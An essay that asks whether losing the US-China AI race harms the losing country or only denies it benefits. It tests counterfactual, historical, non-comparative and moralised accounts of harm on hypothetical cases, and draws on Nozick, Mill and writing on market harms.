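# Does losing a technology race harm the losers or only deny them benefits?

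## What does it mean for a country to lose a technology race?

A technology race is a contest between countries to be first with a technology, or furthest ahead in it, where each expects the lead to bring wealth, military strength or standing. The United States and the Soviet Union ran one in space during the Cold War. A country loses such a race when it tries for the technical lead and fails to get it. This definition covers only the country's technical position, so it leaves open how losing affects its people. They may end up poorer or less safe than they were, or they may end up richer than they were but still poorer than they could have been. It is far from obvious that they would have the same complaint in both cases.

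The United States leads the current technology race, which is in artificial intelligence. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put the best American models about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models across many tests, gave the top American model 65 points in late 2026 and the top Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The lead in hardware is wider. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the United States took about 72 percent of the computing power newly supplied for AI between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent, according to an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. In Chinese state media, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance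 gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Artificial Analysis's scores imply a gap of about 28 percent, so the two sources almost certainly measure performance differently.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins AI "wins", a remark reported in Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* along with his claim to be ahead of China "by a lot". Later that month he described a race with only a winner and a loser, according to the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство в сфере ИИ* (2026). Other governments fear missing the gains from advanced AI while suffering its ill effects, according to *How Middle Powers Can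 Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), and in June 2026 Washington did temporarily cut off foreign access to leading American models. Vashistha (2026) also objects, in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested or governed.

### Income, security and rank

People who talk about winning tend to confuse three benefits. The simplest is income. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported that the White House has measured victory by the market share of the American "stack" (roughly, the chips, the models and the software that runs on them). If the American share rises, everyone else's combined share must fall, though their sales may still grow if the whole market does. Sometimes a country also wants its rival to lose revenue. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI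 company Anthropic, argued that selling American chips to China was self-defeating because the chips help to improve Chinese models. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan replied that such sales take revenue from Chinese firms like Huawei and so slow their technical growth.

Military security is a country's ability to deter or resist attacks and threats. El Balad's Arabic-language report *ترامب* says Trump told reporters in December 2026 that the most powerful weapon in the world is now the computer chip. A country can become less secure even if its own forces don't change, because whether they can resist an attack depends on how strong the rival's forces are. In the extreme case, a rival gains what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it control the rest of the world.

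Rank is a country's position relative to others, so one country can rise only if another falls, whatever happens to anyone's income. Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, a position only one country can hold.

A common criticism of the idea of a race, which Scott makes in *Beyond the Space Race*, is that it turns innovation into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. That description is correct for rank, because one country can move up only if another moves down. It is at best unproven for income, since two countries can both grow richer from the same invention. Security isn't always zero-sum either, since two countries can both become less secure. Trump's talk of one winner and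 one loser therefore fits rank well but fits income and security badly.

Scott's second objection is that AI development has no end point comparable to the space race's milestones, such as reaching orbit or landing on the moon. A country can therefore lose the AI race only as of some date and on some measure, and there is little agreement about the measure. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She found that they treat Chinese electricity, data, talent, commercial success, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and the spread of AI through the economy as signs that China might be winning, even though its best models remain months behind. She argues that much of this has little to do with progress at the frontier. She is probably right, but her point matters less if the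 question is about income, because a country could trail at the frontier for years and still earn more than the leader from using AI.

China may not be running the same race as the United States. In Kelly and Feng's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026), the NPR correspondent Emily Feng notes that Chinese planning documents stress developing AI and applying it quickly, and she asks whether Beijing wants to be first to build the most powerful models. If it does not, a six-month lag is not a defeat by its own standards. Foreign policy analysts cited by Volz and Metz take the opposite view, that both governments believe the race will decide who has the upper hand in arms, technology and trade. On that view, China is the loser for as long as the American lead lasts.

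Most countries are bystanders in a technology race. They never entered it, so they neither lead nor lose, but it still affects them. The Associated Press' *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes one such country, Kazakhstan, whose AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, the American-led group for AI supply chains, and three weeks later to Shanghai to sign up as a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The State Department has since warned that no country can be a trusted partner in the American group while working in earnest for a rival vision. A leader can tell a loser that it accepted the risk of losing when it entered the race, but cannot say this to a bystander.

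### Why it matters whether a loss is a harm

Most people think the duty not to harm foreigners is stricter than the duty to benefit them. On this view, a government may favour its own citizens when it shares out gains, but it may not impose losses on outsiders for their sake. A government that builds hospitals at home before it pays for any abroad attracts little blame, even if the same money would cure more people abroad. But if it keeps its towns clean by piping their sewage into a neighbour's river, it cannot defend itself by saying that its citizens come first.

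American policy openly favours Americans in sharing the gains from AI. The government's web page for its *AI Action Plan* promises a golden age "for the American people". After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said he would rather not merge the two countries' AI efforts because a country that is ahead does not open up mutual access. Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI* reports the remark in Romanian. If outsiders only miss out on a share of American gains, the common view leaves Trump a good deal of room to favour Americans, but he needs a different defence if the American lead harms outsiders.

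Some people think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to benefit. They argue that a country can avoid harming everyone at once by holding back, whereas a duty to benefit has no natural end, because there is always another country that could use the money. A harm also takes away something people already had and had planned around. Critics reply that someone who goes without 20 is short of 20 whether it was taken or never given, and that the distinction is suspiciously convenient for rich countries.

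The distinction between harming a country and denying it a benefit can change which of two policies seems worse. Suppose that one policy withholds a gain of 20 from a country and another inflicts a loss of 5 on it. Someone who looks only at amounts will think the first policy four times as bad. Someone who gives harms extra weight will think the second worse if they count a unit of harm as more than four units of withheld benefit. Hardly anyone has an exact figure in mind, but any view on which the duty not to harm is much stricter than the duty to benefit has to allow such reversals.

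Even the stricter duty is not absolute. Successful new products often take customers from foreign firms, but few people conclude that countries must stop inventing things. So even if losing a race harms the losers, the leader may have done nothing wrong.

### Four verdicts on a loss

To harm someone is to make them worse off than some baseline, which is the situation we compare their actual one with. People disagree about which baseline is right. To wrong someone is to treat them in a way they can rightly complain of. Either can happen without the other, so a country that loses a technology race could be harmed, wronged, both or neither.

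A loss may be only a withheld benefit, a gain that someone could have provided but did not. If a neighbour won't lend you his ladder, you are no worse off than before. A loss may also be a harm without being a wrong. If a better bakery opens across the road and takes half a baker's customers, she is worse off than last year, but nobody has wronged her. If her rival had burned down her shop, the harm would have been wrongful, even if the fire cost her less than the competition would have. The last possibility is a wrong without harm. If a stranger steams open your letters, reads them, reseals them and never uses what he learned, you are no poorer, but you can still rightly object.

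Refusing to help someone can wrong them even if it leaves them no worse off than before they asked. A neighbour who refuses to lend you his ladder wrongs you if he had promised it to you, or if your child is at the upper window of a burning house. Likewise, the country that wins a technology race may wrong the losers even if it only withholds a benefit from them, but their complaint must then rest on a promise, an emergency or some other claim to that benefit.

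### Five cases

The following hypothetical cases illustrate the difference between these verdicts. Country B has an income of 100 before the race, adjusted for inflation, and its population stays constant. Another country then takes the lead.

| Case | B's income afterwards | What else is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | The leader could cheaply have lifted B to 120 |
| 2 | 95 | B has lost export markets |
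| 3 | 110 | B has dropped from second to tenth in rank |
| 4 | 110 | B had risen to 125, and the leader extracted 15 by threat |
| 5 | 125 | The leader takes nothing but could take what it liked |

Case 1 is the clearest candidate for a benefit withheld. B keeps everything it had but is 20 short of what it could have had. The word "cheaply" matters because few people would expect the leader to give up 30 of its own so that B could gain 20. Trump's remark about mutual access describes a policy of this general kind, although sharing frontier technology with a military rival might require a large sacrifice.

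B ends with less income than it started with only in Case 2. If the leader simply sold better goods, B is like the baker, and was probably harmed but not wronged. The single figure for B also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. One exporting region may bear the entire fall of 5 while everyone else in the country enjoys cheaper imports.

In Case 3, B is 10 richer than before, but eight countries have overtaken it. B has lost only its rank. Anyone who says the race harmed B must believe either that rank is valuable in itself or that a lower rank will harm B later.

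Case 4 leaves B with the same income as Case 3, so a test that compares only income before and after the race cannot distinguish them. That seems wrong. A thief who takes 15 from someone who has just inherited 25 has still robbed him, and the victim will measure his loss from 125. Case 4 also shows that a larger loss does not always give a stronger complaint. B's people would presumably prefer Case 4, where their income is 110, to Case 2, where it is 95, but they have the stronger grievance in Case 4.

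B is richer in Case 5 than in any other case, but it keeps its income only as long as the leader allows it. If something is wrong here, either B is wronged without being harmed, or the harm is to something other than its income, such as its security. Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe a real dependence of this kind when they write that much of the world relies on the "whims" of the American government for access to the best models. The dependence in Case 5 is more severe, because the leader could take what B already has as well as refuse it something new. "Everyone is hedging," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told the Associated Press. Governments that hedge between Washington and Beijing behave as though being at one power's mercy were bad for them, though they may just be holding out for better terms.

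## Worse off compared with what?

To judge whether a race harmed a country, we can compare how the country fares afterward with how it fared before, how it would have fared without the race, how well any country needs to fare, or how well this one was entitled to fare. Philosophers have based accounts of harm on each of these baselines. They wrote mainly about individual people, so we use B's income here as a measure, rough at best, of how well its people live.

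### Four accounts of harm

On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Purshouse (2016), in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, calls this the dominant theory and credits its best-known statement to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. The account's main attraction is that it isolates the difference the act made. Suppose B's income was going to fall from 100 to 92 because its oil was running out, but the leader's technology made drilling cheaper, so income fell only to 95. B is poorer than before, but it would be strange to blame the leader for a fall that its technology reduced. However, the account also makes harm depend on what the agent would otherwise have given away, or what other people would otherwise have done, which leads to some verdicts that few people accept.

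On the historical account, someone is harmed if they become worse off than they were before. This is easier to apply to countries, because a country's past income is on record, while its income in a world without the race is guesswork. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, gives what is probably the best philosophical argument for the historical account, although he ultimately rejects the account. He considers a case in which Jim breaks a man's arm, but if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The counterfactual account implies that Jim did no harm, because the man would otherwise have lost the arm. Rabenberg calls this absurd. The historical account avoids this result by comparing the broken arm with the sound one the man had before.

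The historical account fits poorly with cases where someone prevents an improvement. Rabenberg imagines Bob, whose cold will clear up today unless somebody warms the room. Somebody warms it, and Bob stays ill for another day. He is no worse off than he was, but most people would say that the person who warmed the room harmed him. A country in a slump could be in the same position. If B's income had dropped to 80 and was about to recover to 100, a rival that kept it at 80 would have harmed it on any ordinary understanding of harm.

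Matthew Hanser deals with such cases by widening the definition of harm to include being prevented from gaining a basic good, such as sight or intelligence, as well as losing one. Rabenberg thinks this goes too far, because it implies that anyone given a good gift instead of a better one has been harmed. He proposes that preventing a benefit harms people only if they stay badly off in that respect. On this view, a government that stops a medical AI system from reaching a country with poor health care harms patients there, but the same ban would not harm people whose health is already good. This is an attractive compromise, but it needs a line between being well off and badly off, and most countries have citizens on both sides of any such line.

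On a non-comparative account, to harm someone is to put them in a bad state, regardless of how they were doing before or would otherwise have done. Seana Shiffrin, a prominent defender, counts states that clash severely with a person's own will. Other versions count states that fall below a minimum of health, income and so on. The account appeals most where comparison is impossible. A child who inherits a painful disease never had an earlier, healthier life, and if the parents had waited they would have had a different child. Philosophers call this puzzle the non-identity problem. Gardner (2014) grants that non-comparative harm is at first an attractive answer to it, but argues that the answer fails. The puzzle could also arise after a technology race, because a technology that transforms a society changes who meets whom. After a few generations, B might contain nobody who would have existed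 without the technology.

But rich people can suffer harm too. Shiffrin denies that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars has been harmed, and Rabenberg finds this strange. He also borrows Hanser's case of a genius who has only average intelligence after a brain injury. Her state is not bad by most people's standards, but the injury certainly harmed her. Many of the countries that could hope to win a race in AI are rich, so on a non-comparative account, losing will tend not to count as a harm to them unless it leaves them in a very bad state.

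Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* proposes that people are harmed if they are worse off than before or if their lives go badly in absolute terms. Critics object that this account implies harm whenever a temporary benefit ends, as when B enjoys a short boom and then returns to 100. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* defends the account against its critics.

On a moralised account, to harm someone is to leave them worse off than they were entitled to be. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom one can harm another "by denying him what is due to him". On this account, a neighbour who promised you his ladder harms you by keeping it, but a baker does not harm her rival by being better. Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, takes a related view that is orthodox among legal theorists. A person suffers harm in the legal sense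 when someone invades one of their interests, meaning something in which they have a real stake rather than a mere wish. A football fan who has not bet on the match may be miserable when his team loses, but he has usually lost nothing of his own. Some of the disappointment in a country that loses a technology race is surely of this kind.

A moralised account cannot help anyone find out whether a country has a complaint, because we would need to know whether B had a right to its markets before we could say that losing them harmed B. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, also argues, following Ben Bradley, that such accounts miss obvious harms. Someone who kills an attacker in justified self-defence harms him, and a boulder that falls on a hiker by chance harms her just as much as if somebody had pushed it. It seems better to leave entitlements out of the definition of harm and consider them when asking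 whether the harm was also a wrong.

### How the accounts judge the five cases

The table shows whether the leader harmed country B under each account, judged by B's income unless otherwise stated. The assumptions are that B's income would have stayed at 100 if nobody had won the race, that 80 is enough for a decent life, and that the leader competed fairly until it made the threat in Case 4.

| Case | Counterfactual | Historical | Non-comparative | Moralised |
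|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B stays at 100 but could have had 120 | Only if the leader would otherwise have shared | No | No | No, unless the leader owed B help |
| 2. B falls to 95 after losing markets | Yes, by 5 | Yes, by 5 | No | No |
| 3. B rises to 110 but drops to tenth | No | No | No | No |
| 4. B rises to 125, then loses 15 to a threat | Win: no. Threat: yes, by 15 | Win: no. Threat: yes, by 15 | Not by income; perhaps, if the threat overrides B's will | Win: no. Threat: yes |
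| 5. B has 125 at the leader's mercy | No | No | Not by income; perhaps, if dependence clashes with B's will | Only if B was entitled to independence |

Case 2 divides the accounts most evenly. B is 5 worse off on either comparison, so it is harmed on both comparative accounts. It is not harmed on a non-comparative account, because 95 is still enough for a decent life, though it would be if the minimum were 98. Nor is it harmed on a moralised account, because it had no right to the foreign customers it lost to a better product. Whether to call that loss harmless or a harm without a wrong is largely a dispute about words, since both sides agree that B has no grievance.

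The accounts all give the same verdict on Case 3 only because the table leaves out rank. Rabenberg thinks we should apply both comparative accounts to each part of a person's well-being separately. For example, a drug that cures a paralysed left hand but paralyses a finger on the right harms the patient in one respect, though it helps greatly overall. If rank is part of a country's well-being, B also suffered a harm in one respect.

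Case 4 needs separate verdicts on the leader's win and its threat. The threat has to be judged from 125, like the theft from the heir, even though the leader's own success gave B the money. If the win and the threat are treated as a single event, B gained 10, and the leader would no doubt prefer to describe it that way.

If a win makes the threat possible, the win itself can harm B. In Case 4, B gains 25 from the technology and loses 15 to extortion, so the win leaves it 10 better off overall. Had the leader extorted 30, B would have ended at 95, which is 5 lower than without the win. So on the counterfactual account, a win harms B overall only if the extortion that follows from it exceeds B's gains from the technology, but the extortion harms B by its full amount either way.

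On the "worse than nothing" account, which the philosopher Daniel Immerman has defended, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them at all. Johansson and Risberg reply in *The worse than nothing account of harm* with a case in which Alexandra sings for Brianna and also kicks her. Brianna enjoys the song so much that she would have been worse off if Alexandra had done nothing to her, so the account implies, absurdly, that the kick did no harm. The account gets Case 4 wrong for the same reason. B would have had 100 rather than 110 if the leader had never affected it, so the account implies that the leader did B no harm.

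In Case 5 every comparison of income favours the leader. Shiffrin's version of the non-comparative account comes closest to explaining what might be wrong, because B's people presumably don't want to live at another country's mercy. But for her, harm requires a substantial conflict or a severe gap between people's will and their situation, and it is hard to say whether a power the leader never uses creates either.

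### Is withholding a benefit a harm after all?

On the counterfactual account, many failures to help seem to count as harms. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, since Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. A leader that planned to share its technology and then decided not to would be in Batman's position, and on this account the missing 20 in Case 1 would be a harm.

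Hanna replies that the account does not make every failure to help a harm. Under the account, harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, and there are endless things Batman could have given Robin but never would have. So a leader that never seriously considered sharing did not harm B by failing to share. But Hanna accepts that Batman's change of mind harms Robin a little. He thinks the Joker harmed Robin, and since the Joker did so only by getting Batman to change his mind, it would be odd if the change of mind were harmless.

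Applied to countries, this has the awkward result that a selfish leader that never thinks of sharing does B no harm, while a more generous one that nearly shares and then decides against it harms B by 20, although B ends up with 100 either way. Hanna can fairly answer that the size of a harm does not settle how strong the reasons against it are, but then calling something a harm tells us much less than people usually assume.

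*Harming as making worse off* (Purves 2019) adds a condition that would restore the ordinary distinction between harming and failing to benefit. An event harms someone only if it makes them as badly off as they are, rather than merely allowing them to be. If Robin's new clubs are already on his porch and the Joker removes them, the Joker makes him worse off. If Batman instead keeps the clubs in his own garage, he only allows Robin to go without them. A leader that keeps its best models at home is like Batman. If it intercepted chips that a third country had already shipped to B, it would be more like the Joker.

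Critics have found cases that Purves's condition does not handle. Suppose the leader was about to give B its best model, which would have raised B's income from 100 to 120, but instead gives it last year's model, which raises it to 115. The gift makes B's income what it is, and without it B would have had more, so on Purves's account the gift is a harm. Yet on the same account, if the leader had kept both models and left B at 100, it would only have failed to benefit B. It can't be right that the act that leaves B better off is the harmful one. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg defend a general principle that rules out such results: an act that would harm someone cannot leave her much better off than another act that would benefit her. They argue that the ordinary counterfactual account violates this principle too. Justin Klocksiem has tried to rescue that account by separating the claim that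 there is harm from the claim that some agent did it, but *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) criticises this move.

Neil Feit's *Bad things* (2023) defends and extends the counterfactual account at book length. In earlier papers he argued that failures to benefit can be harms, and that harm should play a smaller part in ethics than philosophers usually give it. If harm matters less than people think, counting a withheld gift as a harm is less of a problem. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence is unsuccessful. Counting every withheld gain as a harm would certainly be a problem in arguments about technology races, because it would rule out the common view that harming foreigners is worse than not benefiting them. Purves concludes that anyone who wants to keep this asymmetry must accept a real distinction between making and allowing. He is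 probably right, even if nobody has yet stated the distinction in a way that escapes counterexamples.

Alastair Norcross goes further. He holds that an act is better for someone than some alternatives and worse than others, and denies that there is any further fact about whether it really harms them. On his view, the leader in Case 1 left B worse off than if it had shared its technology and better off than if it had made threats, and neither comparison settles whether it harmed B. *Some acts really harm* (Eggleston 2025) defends the standard account against him. Norcross may be wrong about harm in general, but it is still good practice to name the alternative, because leaders like to compare themselves with a more brutal winner, while losers compare them with a more generous one.

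### "If we had not won, they would have"

Suppose that in Case 2 B would have had only 90 if the leader's main rival had won. With the leader's win, it has 95. On the counterfactual account, the win now benefits B by 5 instead of harming it by 5, although B still has less than the 100 it started with. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have done similar damage. When Jim breaks the man's arm, he preempts Joe.

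The leader's defence rests on two factual claims, that the rival would otherwise have won and that B would then have been worse off. The first is rarely certain. Suppose the rival would have won with probability *p*, and that B would have stayed at 100 if neither had won. B's expected income without the leader's win is then 100 − 10*p*, which is below 95 only if the rival was more likely than not to win (*p* > 1/2). The size of B's gain or loss also depends on when the rival would have won. If that would have happened two years later, the leader's win cost B 5 in each of those two years and has saved it 5 a year since.

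The leader also cannot take the rival's progress as given. A rival that hurried because the leader was racing might have moved more slowly, or never started, if the leader had held back. A leader that helped create the danger of a worse winner deserves less credit for averting it.

Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is the classic discussion of this kind of excuse. It distinguishes the excuse that somebody else would have done the same from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred armed bandits each take one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but together they take everyone's lunch. Glover thought that this did not excuse the bandits, because tiny losses add up. The winner of a technology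 race cannot claim that its contribution was tiny, so it has to say that somebody else would have done the same. Glover took this excuse more seriously, because he cared chiefly about results, and refusing to act saves nobody if it changes nothing. But he also stressed that acts have side effects, including effects on what other people do. A country that declines to race might make its rivals less afraid, or it might simply let them win.

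Derek Parfit took up Glover's problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by considering what people do together. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman changed the outcome, but together they killed him. Parfit argued that an act that makes nobody worse off can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Feit has since developed an account of plural harm, which Purves summarises. Roughly, several events together harm someone if that person would have been better off had none of them occurred, and no smaller group of those events meets the same condition.

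This fits the race well. If neither country had tried to win, B would have had 100. The leader's win and the rival's bid therefore together harm B by 5, even though the leader's win alone benefits it by 5. B can consistently be glad that the leader beat the rival and resent that they raced at all. Judging the two countries together also stops each from excusing itself by pointing to the other. Otherwise, if they would have been equally bad winners, B would have lost 5 without anyone having harmed it.

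Judith Jarvis Thomson once held a version of the historical account, but by 2011 she had replaced it with a revised counterfactual account, largely in response to preemption. On the revised account, you harm someone if you cause them to be in one state and, by the same means, prevent them from being in a better one. In her example, a villain throws acid in a victim's eyes, and a bystander applies a neutraliser in time to save part of the victim's sight. Both caused the victim's dim vision, but only the villain prevented good vision. Rabenberg objects that the account is too broad, because a doctor who cures a dying patient but leaves one finger slightly sore would count as harming the patient if the cure prevented the finger from being painless.

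Even so, Thomson's example is useful for judging leaders who defend themselves by pointing to a worse rival. They think of themselves as the bystander, which is fair if the rival's technology was already taking B's markets and the leader's limited the damage. But if B lost its markets to the leader's own products while the rival's were still being designed, the leader is more like Jim, who broke a healthy arm before anyone else had touched it. Case 2 seems closer to Jim's.

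Hanna thinks that Jim's act was harmful in one respect but not overall, since the victim would have fared no better without it. He is stricter when the same agent would have carried out the worse alternative. In a case from Norcross, a violent man called Knight chokes someone but, thanks to anger management, does not dismember him. Hanna compares the choking with Knight not trying to hurt his victim at all, because Knight was free to leave him alone. By the same reasoning, a leader that extorts 15 from B does not benefit B by not extorting 30.

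If the rival would have extorted 30, however, under Hanna's rule the leader can still say that B is better off than it would have been. That may well be true, and B's government would be foolish to ignore it when choosing whom to support. But it doesn't give the leader a right to extort the 15, just as a burglar has to return what he stole even if another burglar would soon have stolen more.

### The drug and the water hole

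Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) takes a more permissive view of what a winner may keep. Nozick believed in strong property rights but limited them with a proviso adapted from John Locke. Under this proviso, someone may make an unowned thing their own only if others are no worse off than if it had stayed free for everyone to use, or if the new owner compensates them. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The owner of one of several water holes may not do so either if all the others dry up, even though he did nothing to cause it.

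Nozick contrasts the water hole with a new drug that a medical researcher makes from ordinary chemicals and refuses to sell except on his terms. Nozick thinks this does not violate the proviso, because the patients would have had no drug without the researcher, and they can still get the same chemicals and try to make the drug themselves. He also thinks a newcomer who takes a seller's customers does not worsen the seller's position in the sense that matters. On his view, B has no complaint in Case 1, where the leader keeps its technology to itself, or in Case 2, where B loses its export markets to a fair competitor.

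Many people will reject even the verdict that the researcher may withhold the drug. If patients are dying and he could easily save them, he seems to wrong them by refusing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a different objection, that Nozick's baseline is too favorable to whoever arrives first. Nozick asks how others would have fared if nobody had owned the thing, but ignores how they would have fared if they had owned it themselves. A country that would have developed the technology a year later can make the same objection.

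Nozick partly met it in the case of inventions. He thought that a patent should not stop people from using something they had invented independently, and that it should expire around when somebody else would have made the same discovery. Under this reasoning, a leader that is six months ahead would get about six months of exclusive use, but no right to stop a slower rival from using methods the rival had worked out for itself.

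The methods behind a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, are like the recipe for the drug, since one country can know them without preventing another from finding them. The computing power needed to use them is a harder case. Nozick's defence of the researcher holds only if the researcher didn't make the chemicals scarce, and the large American share of new computing power at least raises the question whether the leader is using up what others need to catch up. But chips are manufactured goods, and American demand helps to pay for factories that make more of them. So a large share of the chips is not in itself like owning the only water hole, though it becomes more like it if others can neither buy chips nor build their own.

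AI also differs from the drug in a more important way. The researcher's patients need the drug badly, but their need alone does not trigger Nozick's proviso, because without him they would be just as ill. But a country without advanced AI might be worse off than if nobody had ever built it, since the leader could use it to overpower the country's defences or make threats.

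## Why may a firm or a scientist beat a rival?

Nozick thought that a seller has no grounds for complaint against a newcomer who takes their customers. Almost everyone agrees about ordinary shops, and most people think the same of a scientist who publishes first, but they disagree about why. A country can justify its lead by comparing itself with a better shop only if the reason the shop may beat its rivals also applies to countries.

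John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reason in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He accepted that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's losses, wasted effort and disappointment. But he thought that mankind did better overall if people pursued their aims without worrying about such effects, and that society therefore gives disappointed competitors no right, "either legal or moral", to be spared them. Society should step in only against those who win by "fraud or treachery, and force". Mill would therefore let a candidate win a post by studying harder than the others, but not by buying the exam questions or forcibly keeping a rival from the exam.

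By then, English judges had been hearing claims from disappointed competitors for centuries. In 1410 two masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school in the town. The masters had charged 40 pence a quarter for each child, but after the new school opened they could get only 12. The court gave them nothing. One of the judges compared the newcomer to a man who builds a mill near his neighbour's and takes some of its trade. Lawyers still call this kind of loss *damnum absque injuria*, damage without a legal injury.

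The schoolmaster came up again in *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), a case about a man who fired guns to scare wild ducks away from his neighbour's pond, where the neighbour caught them for a living. Chief Justice Holt said that a master who drew pupils away by opening a new school owed the old school nothing. But if someone lay in wait on the road with guns and frightened the children off, the old master could sue him for the loss of his pupils, even if a new school would have drawn away just as many.

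Feinberg explained such differences by rights. In *Harm to Others* (1984) he accepted that losing to a competitor sets back a person's interests. But he was defending the harm principle, which treats harm to others as a reason for the state to coerce people, and for that purpose he counted a setback as a harm only if it violated the victim's rights. The old schoolmaster had no right to his pupils' fees, so the new school did not harm him in this sense. The man with the guns threatened the children, so it is less clear which of the master's rights he would have violated.

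### What a competitor takes

Suppose a firm sells 100 units a year at 10 each, and each unit costs 7 to make, so its profit is 300. A competitor then forces the price down to 8. If the firm still sells 100 units, its profit falls by 200 to 100, and its buyers pay 200 less. Nobody has destroyed anything, and the same goods reach the same people. Thomson coined the term "market harm" for losses like the firm's, which reach people only through changed prices or supply. Economists call them pecuniary externalities.

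The gains usually exceed the losses. A lower price attracts buyers who thought 10 was too much. If the firm sells 20 more units to people who value them at 9 on average, those buyers gain 20 and the firm earns another 20. Or the competitor may take the whole market because it can make each unit for 6. The old firm loses its profit of 300, while the buyers gain 200 and the competitor earns 200. The net gain is 100, which is what the cheaper method saves on 100 units. If the competitor had instead burned down a warehouse with 100 units in it, goods that cost 700 to make would be lost.

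Economists therefore treat arson and pollution as waste, but price changes as part of a working market. They count only money, however, and a loss of 200 can hurt a struggling seller much more than saving 0.2 each helps a thousand comfortable buyers.

### Is efficiency a good enough reason?

Economists call an arrangement efficient if nobody could gain from changing it without somebody else losing. Price changes in a competitive market pass this test, and for that reason many people who believe in the harm principle exempt market harms from it. Endörfer (2021) argues in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?* that they can't consistently do so.

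He compares two cases. PollMed, a drug company, dumps toxic waste in a river, which damages the livers of villagers who drink the water downstream. Ann lives on what she earns from an apple stall until CheapPears, a larger company, sets up next to her, undercuts her and puts her out of business. Both companies cause serious harm, but most people want the state to stop only PollMed. An economist would explain that CheapPears has given Ann's customers a better deal at her expense, whereas PollMed makes too many drugs because it doesn't pay for the damage to the villagers' health.

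But people can sometimes bargain pollution away, as the economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960. Suppose a corrupt judge gives PollMed the right to pollute. Dumping is worth $500 to the company and clean water is worth $600 to the villagers, so they pay it $501 to stop. PollMed gains $1 compared with dumping, the villagers gain $99 compared with drinking the waste, and the outcome is efficient. In Endörfer's version, Alice enjoys breaking legs. Breaking Bob's legs is worth $50 to her and keeping them whole is worth $60 to him, so he pays her $51 not to break them, which is also efficient. If efficiency is enough reason for the state to stay out of Ann's market, the state should also stay out of Alice's deal with Bob.

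Believers in the harm principle therefore face a dilemma. If they keep an exception for efficient bargains, the principle no longer applies in cases like Bob's, where they surely want it to. If they drop the exception, the state has a reason to protect Ann as well. Endörfer would drop the exception, but he says that other reasons can outweigh the state's reason to protect someone, and that the state has this reason only when a person, rather than a firm, suffers a severe loss. The loss of 200 in the example above would probably not qualify if it came out of rich shareholders' dividends.

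A defender of markets can answer that Alice threatened Bob, so he did not trade voluntarily, while CheapPears threatened nobody. That is right, but the answer depends on Bob having a claim to his legs that Ann does not have to her customers, rather than on efficiency. So Endörfer seems to have shown that efficiency alone cannot separate fair competition from extortion. Country B in Case 4 is in Bob's position rather than Ann's, because it hands over 15 to avoid something worse.

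Endörfer also suggests that Mill exempted market harms. Saunders disagrees in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms*. Mill held that only harm to others can justify coercion, but he did not think such harm always justifies it. On this reading, competitors do harm each other and society may regulate them, but it usually refrains because free trade works better. Mill called trade a social act and based the case for free trade on grounds "different from, though equally solid with" the principle of liberty. He would even have let the law restrict childbearing where more workers would push down wages, which is a clear example of preventing a market harm.

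Saunders does not dispute the dilemma. But if he is right about Mill, the most famous argument for allowing people to beat a rival depends entirely on the results of competition, so it does not apply where competition does more harm than good.

Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, respond to the dilemma by denying that losses like Ann's are harms, though they agree that if such losses were harms, nothing would exempt them from the principle. They object to Endörfer's definition, which counts severe losses of welfare as harms. If Taylor Swift wanted to retire, her fans would be devastated, so on his definition the state would have a reason to force her to keep singing. With hundreds of millions of fans, that reason might even outweigh her wish to retire. Kogelmann and Carroll prefer Feinberg's definition, on which the fans suffer no harm because they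 have no right to her songs.

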